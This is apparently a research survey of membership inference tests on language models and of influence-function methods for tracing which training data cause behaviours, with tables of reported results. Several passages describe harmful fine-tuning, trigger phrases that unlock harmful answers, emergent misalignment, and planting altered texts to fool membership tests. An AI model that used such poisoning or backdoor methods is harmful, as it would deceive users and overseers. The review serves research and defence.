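Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, were the first to warn that such tests might be detecting a text's age instead of its membership. They found that the AUC rose as the time gap between the two groups widened. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a critical review of the field, then trained a classifier that only counts words and never uses the language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, mostly by using the years the passages mention. The membership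 test published with the benchmark had reached 0.74 on LLaMA-30B.

Less obvious differences are hard to remove. One benchmark used old books that the online library Project Gutenberg had released before or after the model's training, with original publication dates matched between the two groups. The reviewers also cut the first and last tenth of each book, where the library's standard notices appear. Word counts still gave an AUC of 0.89, partly because of old spellings such as "mediæval".

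*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of texts that the open Pythia models had not been trained on. One group was Wikipedia passages that the models' developers had held out, and the other was passages written after 2023. Min-K%, which scores a text by its least probable tokens, still picked out the older passages as members with an AUC of 0.7.

An investigator who compared case histories from 2019 with last year's could make the same mistake, because new drug names alone could separate them.

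Sound evaluations now assign texts to the two groups at random. Some developers of open models publish a random split of their data into training and test texts. On the medical articles in one such collection, the Pile, the word-count classifier scores 0.48, which is no better than chance. Researchers can also insert unique random sequences into the training data, or fine-tune a model on a random part of a dataset. Meeus and colleagues applied published tests, including five recent ones, to a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model using random splits of the Pile. None of the tests did significantly better than guessing.

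Random splits also have a weakness, because held-out texts often overlap with training texts. Duan and colleagues found that members and non-members in the Pile's Wikipedia articles shared 32.5% of their seven-word sequences on average. Discarding the non-members that overlap can again make the two groups differ in wording. With a 20% cut-off, the word-count AUC on the medical articles was 0.78, presumably because only unusual articles remained.

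An outsider testing whether a model was trained on a particular clinical or legal text cannot randomise which texts the developer used. A membership inference test will still produce a score, but the outsider can estimate its false positive rate only with similar texts known to be absent from the training data.

### LiRA on pretrained models

The tests may have failed on random splits either because they were too weak or because single texts leave almost no trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* using LiRA, which compares the target model with reference models trained with and without the text. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on random halves of samples from C4, a collection of web text. The largest sample had about 100 million texts.

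Most of the experiments used 128 reference models with the same architecture, training recipe and data source as the target. An outsider could rarely match this setup, so the results are close to an upper limit on how well weaker tests would do in the same setting.

| Parameters | AUC after one pass over the data |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
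| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. LiRA did better than random guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 256 to 512 raised the AUC on the 140-million-parameter model by only 0.2%.

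When Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, membership was easier to detect in the larger ones, so the low figure for the largest model does not mean that membership becomes undetectable as models grow. With the size fixed at 140 million parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger collections. If these trends hold for current models, their far greater number of parameters would make membership easier to detect, and their far larger training sets would make it harder.

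Repetition during training makes texts easier to detect. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total amount of training. Ten passes raised the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. A judgment that many websites reproduce word for word may therefore be easier to detect than a case report that appeared once. However, the second pass over the half dataset did not significantly increase the share of members detected at very low false positive rates, and a test has to work at those rates for a single result to be reliable.

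LiRA's classifications of individual texts were also unstable. For many members, LiRA had close to a one-half chance of being correct, and this chance varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 0.14. The classification of a text could change with the order of the training data or the model tested.

Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not. Half of all the candidates were members, so a score in this range multiplies the odds of membership by about 2.5 (713/287). If an investigator initially gave a case history a 1% chance of being in the training data, such a score would raise that to about 2.4%.

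Texts seen late in training were easier to detect than those seen early, and longer texts were often easier to detect than short ones. This complicates research on robustness because useful examples could come from any stage. A case history seen early in pretraining may have helped a model learn to ignore irrelevant remarks, but it may be harder to detect by the end of training.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the model could recite the top 1,000 texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability of the next 50. Even the easiest member to reproduce would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of an exact copy. An investigator therefore cannot expect to confirm a positive result by prompting the model to complete the text, and a model that fails to recite a legal ruling may still have been trained on it.

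Membership inference may be particularly difficult on robust models. Jebreel and colleagues studied classifiers of images and purchase records, and found that standard measures against overfitting weakened LiRA while making the classifiers more accurate. LiRA's success closely followed the ratio of the loss on new data to the loss on training data. If the same holds for language models, a membership test would have little to detect in a model that answers new case histories nearly as well as those in its training data.

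### When the training data contain a near-copy

Calibration usually assumes that if a text was absent from training, so were its near-copies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, separately varying whether the training data contains the exact text and whether it contains a near-copy.

In one experiment, 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B were fine-tuned on different selections from 200 news passages that exist in several versions, as happens when many outlets print the same agency report. LiRA, a membership inference attack, was calibrated on models that had trained on no version of the passage, with the threshold set to flag 1% of non-members. When the exact passage was absent from the training data but a near-copy was present, LiRA still flagged it 99.7% of the time. Passages without near-copies were not falsely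 flagged in this way.

If a share $\pi$ of the non-members have a near-copy in the training data, the real false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}=(1-\pi)\times 1\%+\pi\times 99.7\%$$

With $\pi$ at 10%, the rate is 10.9%, about eleven times what the investigator intended.

Removing near-duplicates before training, as many developers do, does not solve the problem of false positives. Liu and colleagues removed passages that scored at least 0.8 on a measure of shared five-token sequences, then retrained the model. For passages whose remaining near-copies scored 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate was 92% at a threshold meant to give 5%. Paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences raised the rate only to 10%, so the effect in this experiment came mainly from shared wording.

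The model keeps some trace of the exact passage even when it has also trained on a near-copy. When every model had trained on a near-copy, the score separated those trained with the exact passage from those trained without it with an AUC of 0.75. But to set the right threshold, an investigator must know about the near-copies and train reference models on them. In one experiment, each text had eight near-copies. Training the reference models on only one of them gave a false positive rate of 70% instead of the intended 5%, and training them on four lowered it to 6%.

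This is a serious problem for a legal claim that a developer used a particular document. Judges quote other rulings at length and clinicians reuse templates for their notes, so near-copies are likely in both fields. A claimant would need other evidence, such as the developer's records, to show that the exact document was in the training data.

For a study of robustness, it may be enough to know that the model trained on some version of the text. Two nearly identical case histories with the same irrelevant remark would probably teach a model much the same thing. Liu and colleagues detected near-copies with an AUC of 0.98 when the exact passage was absent. But counting similar texts as members does not make the tests reliable in general. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone can still make a test give the wrong answer by planting altered texts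 in the training data.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning favours detection because its datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora and developers often make several passes over them at the end of training. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the clinical example. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HealthCareMagic, a set of medical questions and answers, and chose the members at random.

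One membership inference test relies on the fact that a model learns less from an example it has already trained on. In a preliminary experiment, briefly fine-tuning the model further on a mixture of members (examples from its training data) and non-members reduced the loss by 0.125 on average for members and by 0.368 for non-members. An outsider cannot train the model further, so the test imitates extra training through the prompt. It places a related answer, such as a partly masked copy of the real one, before the question and measures how much more probable the real answer becomes. A small increase suggests that the model trained on the example.

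| Test on HealthCareMagic | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, without the model | 0.485 | 0.8% |
| Loss threshold | 0.770 | 4.2% |
| Min-K% | 0.837 | 4.6% |
| Prompt-based test of Lu and colleagues | 0.942 | 17.2% |

The word-count control confirms that the two groups did not differ in any obvious way. The AUC of 0.942 is far higher than any in the pretraining experiments, but the test still misses 83% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, precision would be about 95% if half the candidates were members but only about 15% if one in a hundred were. A positive result could therefore support an existing suspicion about a particular medical answer, but it would be weak evidence in a broad search.

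Detection also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only small matrices added to the model's weights. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared the two on news articles.

| Model | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, full fine-tuning | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, LoRA |
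|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The EZ-MIA test compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. It considers only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, and divides the total increase in the log-probability of the correct tokens by the total decrease. It uses only these tokens because fine-tuning changes little where the model already predicts the right token with confidence. Where the prediction is wrong, training on the text raises the probability of the correct token, even if another token remains more likely.

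EZ-MIA needs no additional training, so it suits medical models whose developers started from an open base model. Meerkat and UltraMedical started from the same Llama 3 model but differed in how well they resisted distraction. An investigator could compare each with that base model and look for case histories that only the more robust one had trained on. This would work much better after full fine-tuning than after LoRA.

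Near-copies cause false positives in this test too. When Liu and colleagues tried EZ-MIA on a fully fine-tuned model, it flagged 63% of the passages that were not in the training data but had near-copies there, at a threshold meant to flag 5%. The high detection rates in the table therefore apply only if an investigator can rule out near-copies of the disputed text.

### Testing a whole collection

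A hospital or publisher may care more about whether a developer used its collection than about any single text. Maini and colleagues developed dataset inference for this purpose. The owner supplies the suspected texts and a private set of texts from the same distribution that the model cannot have trained on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split both sets in two.
2. Run 52 membership tests on the first half of each set.
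3. Fit a linear model that combines the test scores to separate suspected from private texts.
4. Apply it to the second halves and check whether the average combined score differs between them.

Pooling scores across many texts can turn a very weak signal into strong evidence. Suppose the combined score has an AUC of only 0.55 and is normally distributed in both groups. The two averages then differ by about 0.18 standard deviations, so the score is almost useless for telling which group a single text belongs to. But with 1,000 texts in each group, the difference is about four standard errors.

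Maini and colleagues tried dataset inference on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 20 parts of the Pile. On FreeLaw, which contains US court opinions, six representative membership inference tests had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53 on individual texts. Dataset inference with 1,000 texts still distinguished the training opinions from held-out ones with a p-value below 0.001. It did equally well on medical abstracts, and the p-value for full medical articles was 0.01. When both sets were held-out texts, the p-value was at least 0.58 in every part of the Pile, so there were no false positives.

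These are the most encouraging results for legal and medical text in a pretrained model. But pooling also magnifies differences between the suspected and private texts that are unrelated to training. If a change in writing style alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the same calculation would produce an equally strong false positive. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts as the private set. A hospital might have suitable notes by the same clinicians from the same months, but a court that publishes all its rulings would have nothing comparable to hold back.

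The method also requires the model's loss on each text, which a company may not reveal. A positive result would show that the model had trained on at least part of the collection, but not which case histories or rulings the developer had used.

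## Tests with known answers: do influence functions find the right training data?

An investigator who has the training data can skip membership inference, but still needs a reason to trust an influence ranking. Leave-one-out retraining usually takes too much compute, so researchers often build tests whose answers they know in advance. They plant examples that should produce a behaviour, or pick out the examples that have some property, and check whether a method ranks them at the top. Results range from worse than chance to nearly perfect, and much of the spread comes from how researchers decided which examples a method should find.

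*Select or Project?* (2026) uses a simple test that doesn't require planting a behaviour in the model. It rewords each fine-tuning example and checks whether the method ranks the original as the most influential example for its paraphrase. A method that fails this test is unlikely to pass a harder one. But a method could pass just by matching topic or wording, so passing is weak evidence that it finds the examples that cause a model's behaviour.

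### Harmful examples among harmless ones

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on mixtures of 20 harmful examples and up to 230 harmless ones. Each harmful example paired a dangerous request with an answer that complied. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0.24% of a separate set of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning raised this rate to 0.48% with harmless examples alone and to 90.48% with a mixture, so the harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused the change.

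For each harmful answer, several methods then ranked the training examples. The table covers the mixture in which 8% of the examples were harmful. It shows how often a harmful example ranked first and what share of the top 20 were harmful.

| Method | Llama-2: first | Llama-2: top 20 | Mistral: first | Mistral: top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
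| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| Random ranking (expected) | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

DataInf quickly approximates influence for models fine-tuned with LoRA, as these models were. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations at the last token of each text, without using gradients.

LiSSA's 0.3% is far below chance, although its top 20 contained more harmful examples than chance would give. The most likely explanation is that a few harmless examples with very large gradients came first for almost every query. LiSSA did much better when more of the data was harmful, putting a harmful example first for 95% of queries when half the mixture was harmful and for 41% when a quarter was. Representation similarity stayed above 97% on Llama-2 throughout. On Mistral it reliably found one harmful example, but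 in the 8% mixture its top 20 contained only twice as many as chance would give.

Li and colleagues got similar results on other tasks. When trigger phrases unlocked harmful behaviour in Llama-2, LiSSA matched an answer to an example with the same trigger 72% of the time with one trigger, but 43% of the time with five. When the model had to transform sentences in one of ten ways, LiSSA found an example of the same kind for 15% of queries, while representation similarity found one for every query. The exception was simple arithmetic, where LiSSA scored 98%.

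### Why the scores failed

Li and colleagues partly blame the approximation. They argue that LoRA fine-tuning produces a low-rank Hessian, so the loss curves in only a few directions. With damping, the inverse of such a matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and LiSSA reduces to gradient similarity. The nearly identical rows in the table fit this account, but low rank alone does not guarantee that LiSSA will reduce to gradient similarity. The Gauss–Newton curvature is built from gradients, so the training gradients lie in the few directions with curvature. In those directions, the inverse differs from that multiple of the identity unless the damping constant is much larger than the curvature.

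They also point to uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the gradient-based methods had low and unstable accuracy across checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

Their most fundamental objection is that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved Llama-2's parameters equally far, by 0.13, but the share of harmful answers changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless examples and 90.71 with the harmful ones. This is a good argument against measuring influence by distance in parameter space, but it has less force against influence functions. They multiply the movement of the parameters by the gradient of the chosen measure, so two movements of the same length can have very different estimated effects.

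Some of the failure may simply be because Li and colleagues used the plain formula, which does not divide gradients by their lengths. Chang and colleagues searched a whole pretraining corpus for passages that state a given fact. With this normalisation, such a passage appeared in the top ten for 39.3% of facts, compared with 1.5% without it. Without normalisation, long irrelevant passages often ranked highest. Normalised scores no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect, but they seem much better at finding relevant text.

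A bigger problem is how the test defined a correct match. Li and colleagues counted a training example as correct if it belonged to the right category, and did not retrain without particular examples to find out which ones an answer depended on. In one case, the model wrote numbered instructions for insider trading. Representation similarity ranked an example about identity theft first, and DataInf ranked one about recycling paper first. Although its topic is unrelated, the recycling example is also a numbered list, and most tokens in a long answer have little to do with whether it is harmful, so the example could have made that answer more probable. Measuring influence on the contrast between complying and refusing would have removed much of this shared effect.

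Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the subsets that each method selected. Subsets chosen by representation similarity worked better for identifying emotions and transforming sentences, but for arithmetic, all the subsets worked about equally well. This test shows which examples are enough to teach a task, but the original model's answers may have depended on other examples.

### Similar text with the opposite effect

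Representation similarity has no obvious way to tell a helpful example from a harmful one that resembles it. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, tested this by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added safe refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and, in this test, below 0.01 for a random one. The first four methods use Llama-3.1-8B.

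| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity, normalised | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient similarity, plain | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Representation similarity was almost perfect until the data contained similar requests with safe answers. The gradient methods could in principle distinguish refusals from compliant answers, because the two should push the model in opposite directions, but they also ranked many refusals as unsafe. The score of the classifier, which doesn't use attribution, hardly changed. On two smaller models, EK-FAC's score fell from about 0.6 to just over 0.3.

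The same difficulty is worse for robustness. Suppose one case history mentions a neighbour's illness and then gives the correct diagnosis, while another mentions the illness and wrongly adopts it as the diagnosis. The two texts may differ in a single word, so a method that ranks by resemblance would rank them almost equally, even though the first should make a model harder to distract and the second should make it easier.

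Schoenegger and Roth manually compared the training examples that different methods treat as neighbours. BM25, which ranks by shared words, often grouped examples because they used the same prompt template. Gradient similarity, representation similarity and text embeddings grouped many examples by how the model should respond. Refusals, replies that information was missing and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff often appeared together, even when their topics were unrelated. This grouping could help find examples that teach a model to abstain, but it would mix justified refusals with unjustified ones.

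Disagreement between types of method also limits shortcuts, such as searching by shared words to narrow down the documents before computing influence. When Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, accuracy was reliably above 75% only when both methods were of the same type.

### Isolating a property and retraining to check it

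A stronger test uses retraining to confirm that the designated examples matter. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find with a given grammatical pattern from a corpus, then trained one GPT-2 model on the full corpus and another on what was left. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence scores for the first model identified the removed sentences.

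The largest models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. The exception was "There are few cars", which the models learned easily, perhaps from sentences that the filter missed.

Sindlinger and colleagues tried gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on a sample of 5 million training sentences, using the contrast between correct and incorrect test sentences. The table shows the highest share of the top ten training sentences that contained the property, and how BM25 compared.

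| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation ("anymore") | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

BM25 gets a perfect score on reflexives because the task is easy for a keyword search. The correct and incorrect test sentences differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for that word, and nearly any sentence that contains it counts as a hit. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" amounts to searching for "France", which finds many sentences that never mention Paris.

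K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Even the lowest figures for facts in the table are far above chance, since ten random sentences out of 5 million would rarely include one that mentions both halves of a given fact.

Facts were much harder to isolate. Removing the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, and some that mention only one, lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supports from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 261 facts passed the retraining check on Wikipedia, and 52 on the general corpus. Deleting data that supports one behaviour can also improve another, for reasons unrelated to the information it contains about that other behaviour. For example, a model could correctly pick Prague as the Czech capital, where the full model had failed, because "Warsaw" was gone as a competing answer.

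All these results come from small models and a single random seed per model. The researchers also chose patterns that plausibly depend on specific sentences, and resistance to distraction probably depends less on them.

### Relevant examples that lack the property

Counting only the removed sentences as correct treats all others as errors, even though most of K-FAC's other top-ranked sentences were linguistically related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but a model can still learn from it to match "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Similarly, example B in the three-example model supports robustness without containing the spurious cue, so a test that accepted only examples with the cue would count B as an error.

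In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirect examples matter by retraining models without them. They first trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on a smooth loss on the difference in log-probability between a correct and an incorrect sentence. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained. Each new model had the same starting parameters and data order as the original.

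Removing the sentences picked by influence functions lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing a random group with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. This held for every pattern and all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

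The effect was also specific to the pattern. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing sentences selected for a different pattern. When the two patterns were related, such as two kinds of agreement, removing sentences selected for one lowered accuracy on the other by an average of 2.2 points. The selected sentences often shared part of the tested structure. For a test on reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, one selected sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

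For the five patterns with enough direct examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. Accuracy fell less than when they removed the indirect sentences, but the comparison is not quite even because they selected the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones with EK-FAC. Still, the model does seem to learn much of each pattern from indirect sentences. Sentences with the pattern made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential, and never more than about a third.

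Nobody checked the indirect sentences by hand for examples that the filters had missed. The largest falls mostly came from patterns that the models had barely learned. The test sentences came from a few templates, so some of the damage may be to a habit that fits the templates. But these weaknesses don't easily explain the basic finding that influence functions picked out training sentences that looked wrong by the obvious standard but that the models needed.

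### Stating a fact and affecting the answer

Chang and colleagues measured the same gap between relevance and effect when tracing facts in a much larger model. For about 5,400 facts, the table shows how often the top ten retrieved passages included one that states the fact, and how much one further training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the right answer.

| Method | Fact stated in the top ten | Rise in probability, percentage points |
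|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without its curvature correction | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without curvature correction or normalisation | 1.5% | 0.04 |

In a smaller search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar chose raised the fact's probability by 0.90 points, while those known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 points.

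This measure of effect somewhat favours TrackStar, because a gradient at the end of training predicts the effect of one more training step from that point, which is what the test measures. A passage that taught the model the fact early on may have little further effect. Fewer of TrackStar's top passages state the fact when it is very common, and Chang and colleagues suspect this is the reason. The figures are therefore good evidence that BM25 misses passages with a strong effect on the finished model, but weaker evidence about which passages the model originally learned from.

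Many of the influential passages supported a guess at the answer without stating it. For example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The name alone makes a death in Ethiopia more likely. Another top passage described a Dutch writer as coming from Amsterdam, which supports a guess about the writer's native language. Similar influences could explain why a clinical model gives the right diagnosis in one case and is misled by a distraction in the next, if its answer depends on an association that the distraction happens to strengthen.

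The number of candidates also matters. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first correct passage) fell from 0.40 with 300 wrong candidates per fact to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Li and colleagues' mixtures had at most 250 examples, so a method that succeeded on them might still fail on a pretraining corpus.

Text search loses its advantage when the right passage shares fewer words with the question. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the fine-tuned models learned false facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 text search recovered 31% of the supporting passages in its top 50, while normalised gradient similarity and representation similarity each recovered 63%. On the smaller Pythia-1B, gradient similarity recovered 49% and representation similarity 38%.

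No method performed best on every task in DATE-LM. The gradient methods did no better than random selection at choosing fine-tuning data to improve a model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or reasoning benchmarks. A weighted form of representation similarity beat random selection on general knowledge by about two points. A method's success at finding the source of a fact therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it can find data that would improve a skill.

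### Replacing the loss with an internal concept

When the target is a general tendency, the loss on one response may be the wrong measure, because it also depends on the topic and wording of that response. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with the strength of a concept inside the model:

$$f_v(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x;\theta)$$

Here $a(x;\theta)$ is the vector of activations at one layer when the model processes the test text $x$, and $v$ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait. One way to find $v$ is to train a simple classifier on the activations. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, so the score estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait's internal signal.

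Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each with half its examples bad. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the top ones, retrained the model, and had another language model score its answers for a trait they call "evil". On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

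Retraining also showed that the planted labels were too crude: they had only two categories, but some bad examples evidently did far more damage than others. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, the trait score was near 1 out of 100 after training on everything and about ten times higher after training on the selected subset.

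For example, the methods found different training text for a query about revenge. The model's answer mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech along with violence. Ordinary influence functions found text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence found text about oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories.

The advantage is less clear when bad examples are rare. Half of each synthetic dataset was bad, the same proportion at which LiSSA did well for Li and colleagues. In a real collection of assistant conversations, 2% to 3% were toxic. The best method there was a simpler one that uses no gradients and only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction. Training on the safest 5% of the data by this measure gave the same conversation score as training on all of it, but a trait score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. The simpler method was also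 about 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad data looked unlike the test questions, as with incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

To study robustness, a developer might look for an activation direction that separates cases where the model follows a distraction from cases where the model ignores the distraction. A single direction may not capture this difference. Even if one does, the score predicts a change in activations, and the model's answers might not change with them.

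### When robustness has no single source

Planted examples are usually few and distinctive, but whatever makes a model ignore a parrot in a case history is more likely to be spread over thousands of ordinary documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests the effect of this spread by fine-tuning models with 4 billion parameters on invented facts and varying how many differently worded documents state each fact. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, recall is the share of those documents that the attribution method ranks in its top $N$.

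When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. In a second task, the model had to sort objects by one attribute and ignore the others, which is fairly similar to ignoring a distraction. On this task, no gradient method exceeded a recall of 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because each invented fact had its own distinctive words, but resistance to distraction has no distinctive words. Representation similarity was weak throughout, although it had been very successful in Li and colleagues' test.

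Two changes recovered much of the lost performance. Under the usual loss, the tokens of a well-learned fact have tiny gradients, which the rest of the document outweighs. Replacing the loss with log-odds, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the recall of plain gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting with 50 documents per fact. Log-odds also did better in a retraining test on a separate set of real facts, where removing TRAK's top-ranked documents lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with log-odds. Selecting tokens helped little in that test, and it may not suit robustness either. A few tokens can contain the evidence for a fact, but it is hard to say which tokens of a case history would teach a model to disregard a remark.

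Precision in the top ten can also mislead when a behaviour has many sources. If 1,000 case histories support resistance to distraction, a ranking could place ten of them first and score 100%, yet removing those ten would have no measurable effect on the model. To change the behaviour, an investigator needs a method that recovers most of the group, and even representation similarity did this poorly on Mistral.

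None of these studies planted examples that make a model harder to distract, but Dai and colleagues' design works without them. A developer could rank the training data by influence on the difference in losses between altered and original questions, remove the top 2.5%, and retrain. If the model became much easier to distract than after the removal of a matched random 2.5%, the ranking would have found data that supports robustness, whether or not any of the removed texts contained a distraction. The size of the drop in robustness would also indicate how concentrated that support is. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the models scored 82% on a pattern involving the word "only", and removing its indirect evidence lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. The original score did not show that the skill depended on so little of the data.

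## Retraining experiments on refusal and abstention

Dai and colleagues checked their influence rankings by retraining small models without the top-ranked sentences, and the models lost much of their grammatical ability. The closest experiments on robust behaviour use questions or requests that a model should not answer, because they are unanswerable or harmful. In these experiments, deleting the selected examples often has no more effect than deleting random ones, but replacing their responses can change the behaviour a great deal.

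### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the same 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of prompts and responses. They used EK-FAC to score how each example influenced the log-probability of abstaining on their 300 queries. They then took the 1,600 top-ranked examples (2.5%), which should support abstention, and the 1,600 bottom-ranked ones, which should weaken it. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because Alice is fictional. In a bottom-ranked example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compares them anyway.

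The researchers then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after making one of three changes to a selected group:

- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight in the loss.
- They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with abstaining ones, drawn from 80 templates.

They made the same changes to random groups of equal size.

The influence formula predicts that doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples will make a model abstain more, and that deleting them will make it abstain less. But the actual effects differed between models and stages of training, were sometimes in the opposite direction, and were not consistently larger than those of the random baseline. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, did not help.

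New responses had a much clearer effect. The table gives abstention recall, with precision in brackets. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 (0.66) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.43 (0.63) | 0.49 (0.62) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 (0.75) | 0.48 (0.67) | 0.56 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.64) |
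| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 (0.73) | 0.47 (0.72) | 0.63 (0.66) | 0.49 (0.72) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 (0.77) | 0.50 (0.73) | 0.60 (0.71) | 0.63 (0.68) |

In every model, rewriting the top- or bottom-ranked examples raised recall more than rewriting random ones, though only slightly for Gemma's bottom-ranked group. The effect grew with the number of rewritten examples. On the smallest model, Luo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with other ways of choosing the examples, including TRAK, gradient similarity and the size of the loss. The examples EK-FAC chose had the largest lasting effect, and most of the other methods stayed close to random selection.

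The rankings were partly shared between models. The top 1,600 examples for OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B overlapped by 41.5%, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Rewriting examples chosen with the 1-billion-parameter model also generally worked much better than rewriting random ones in the three larger models, so a developer might be able to avoid computing influence on a large model.

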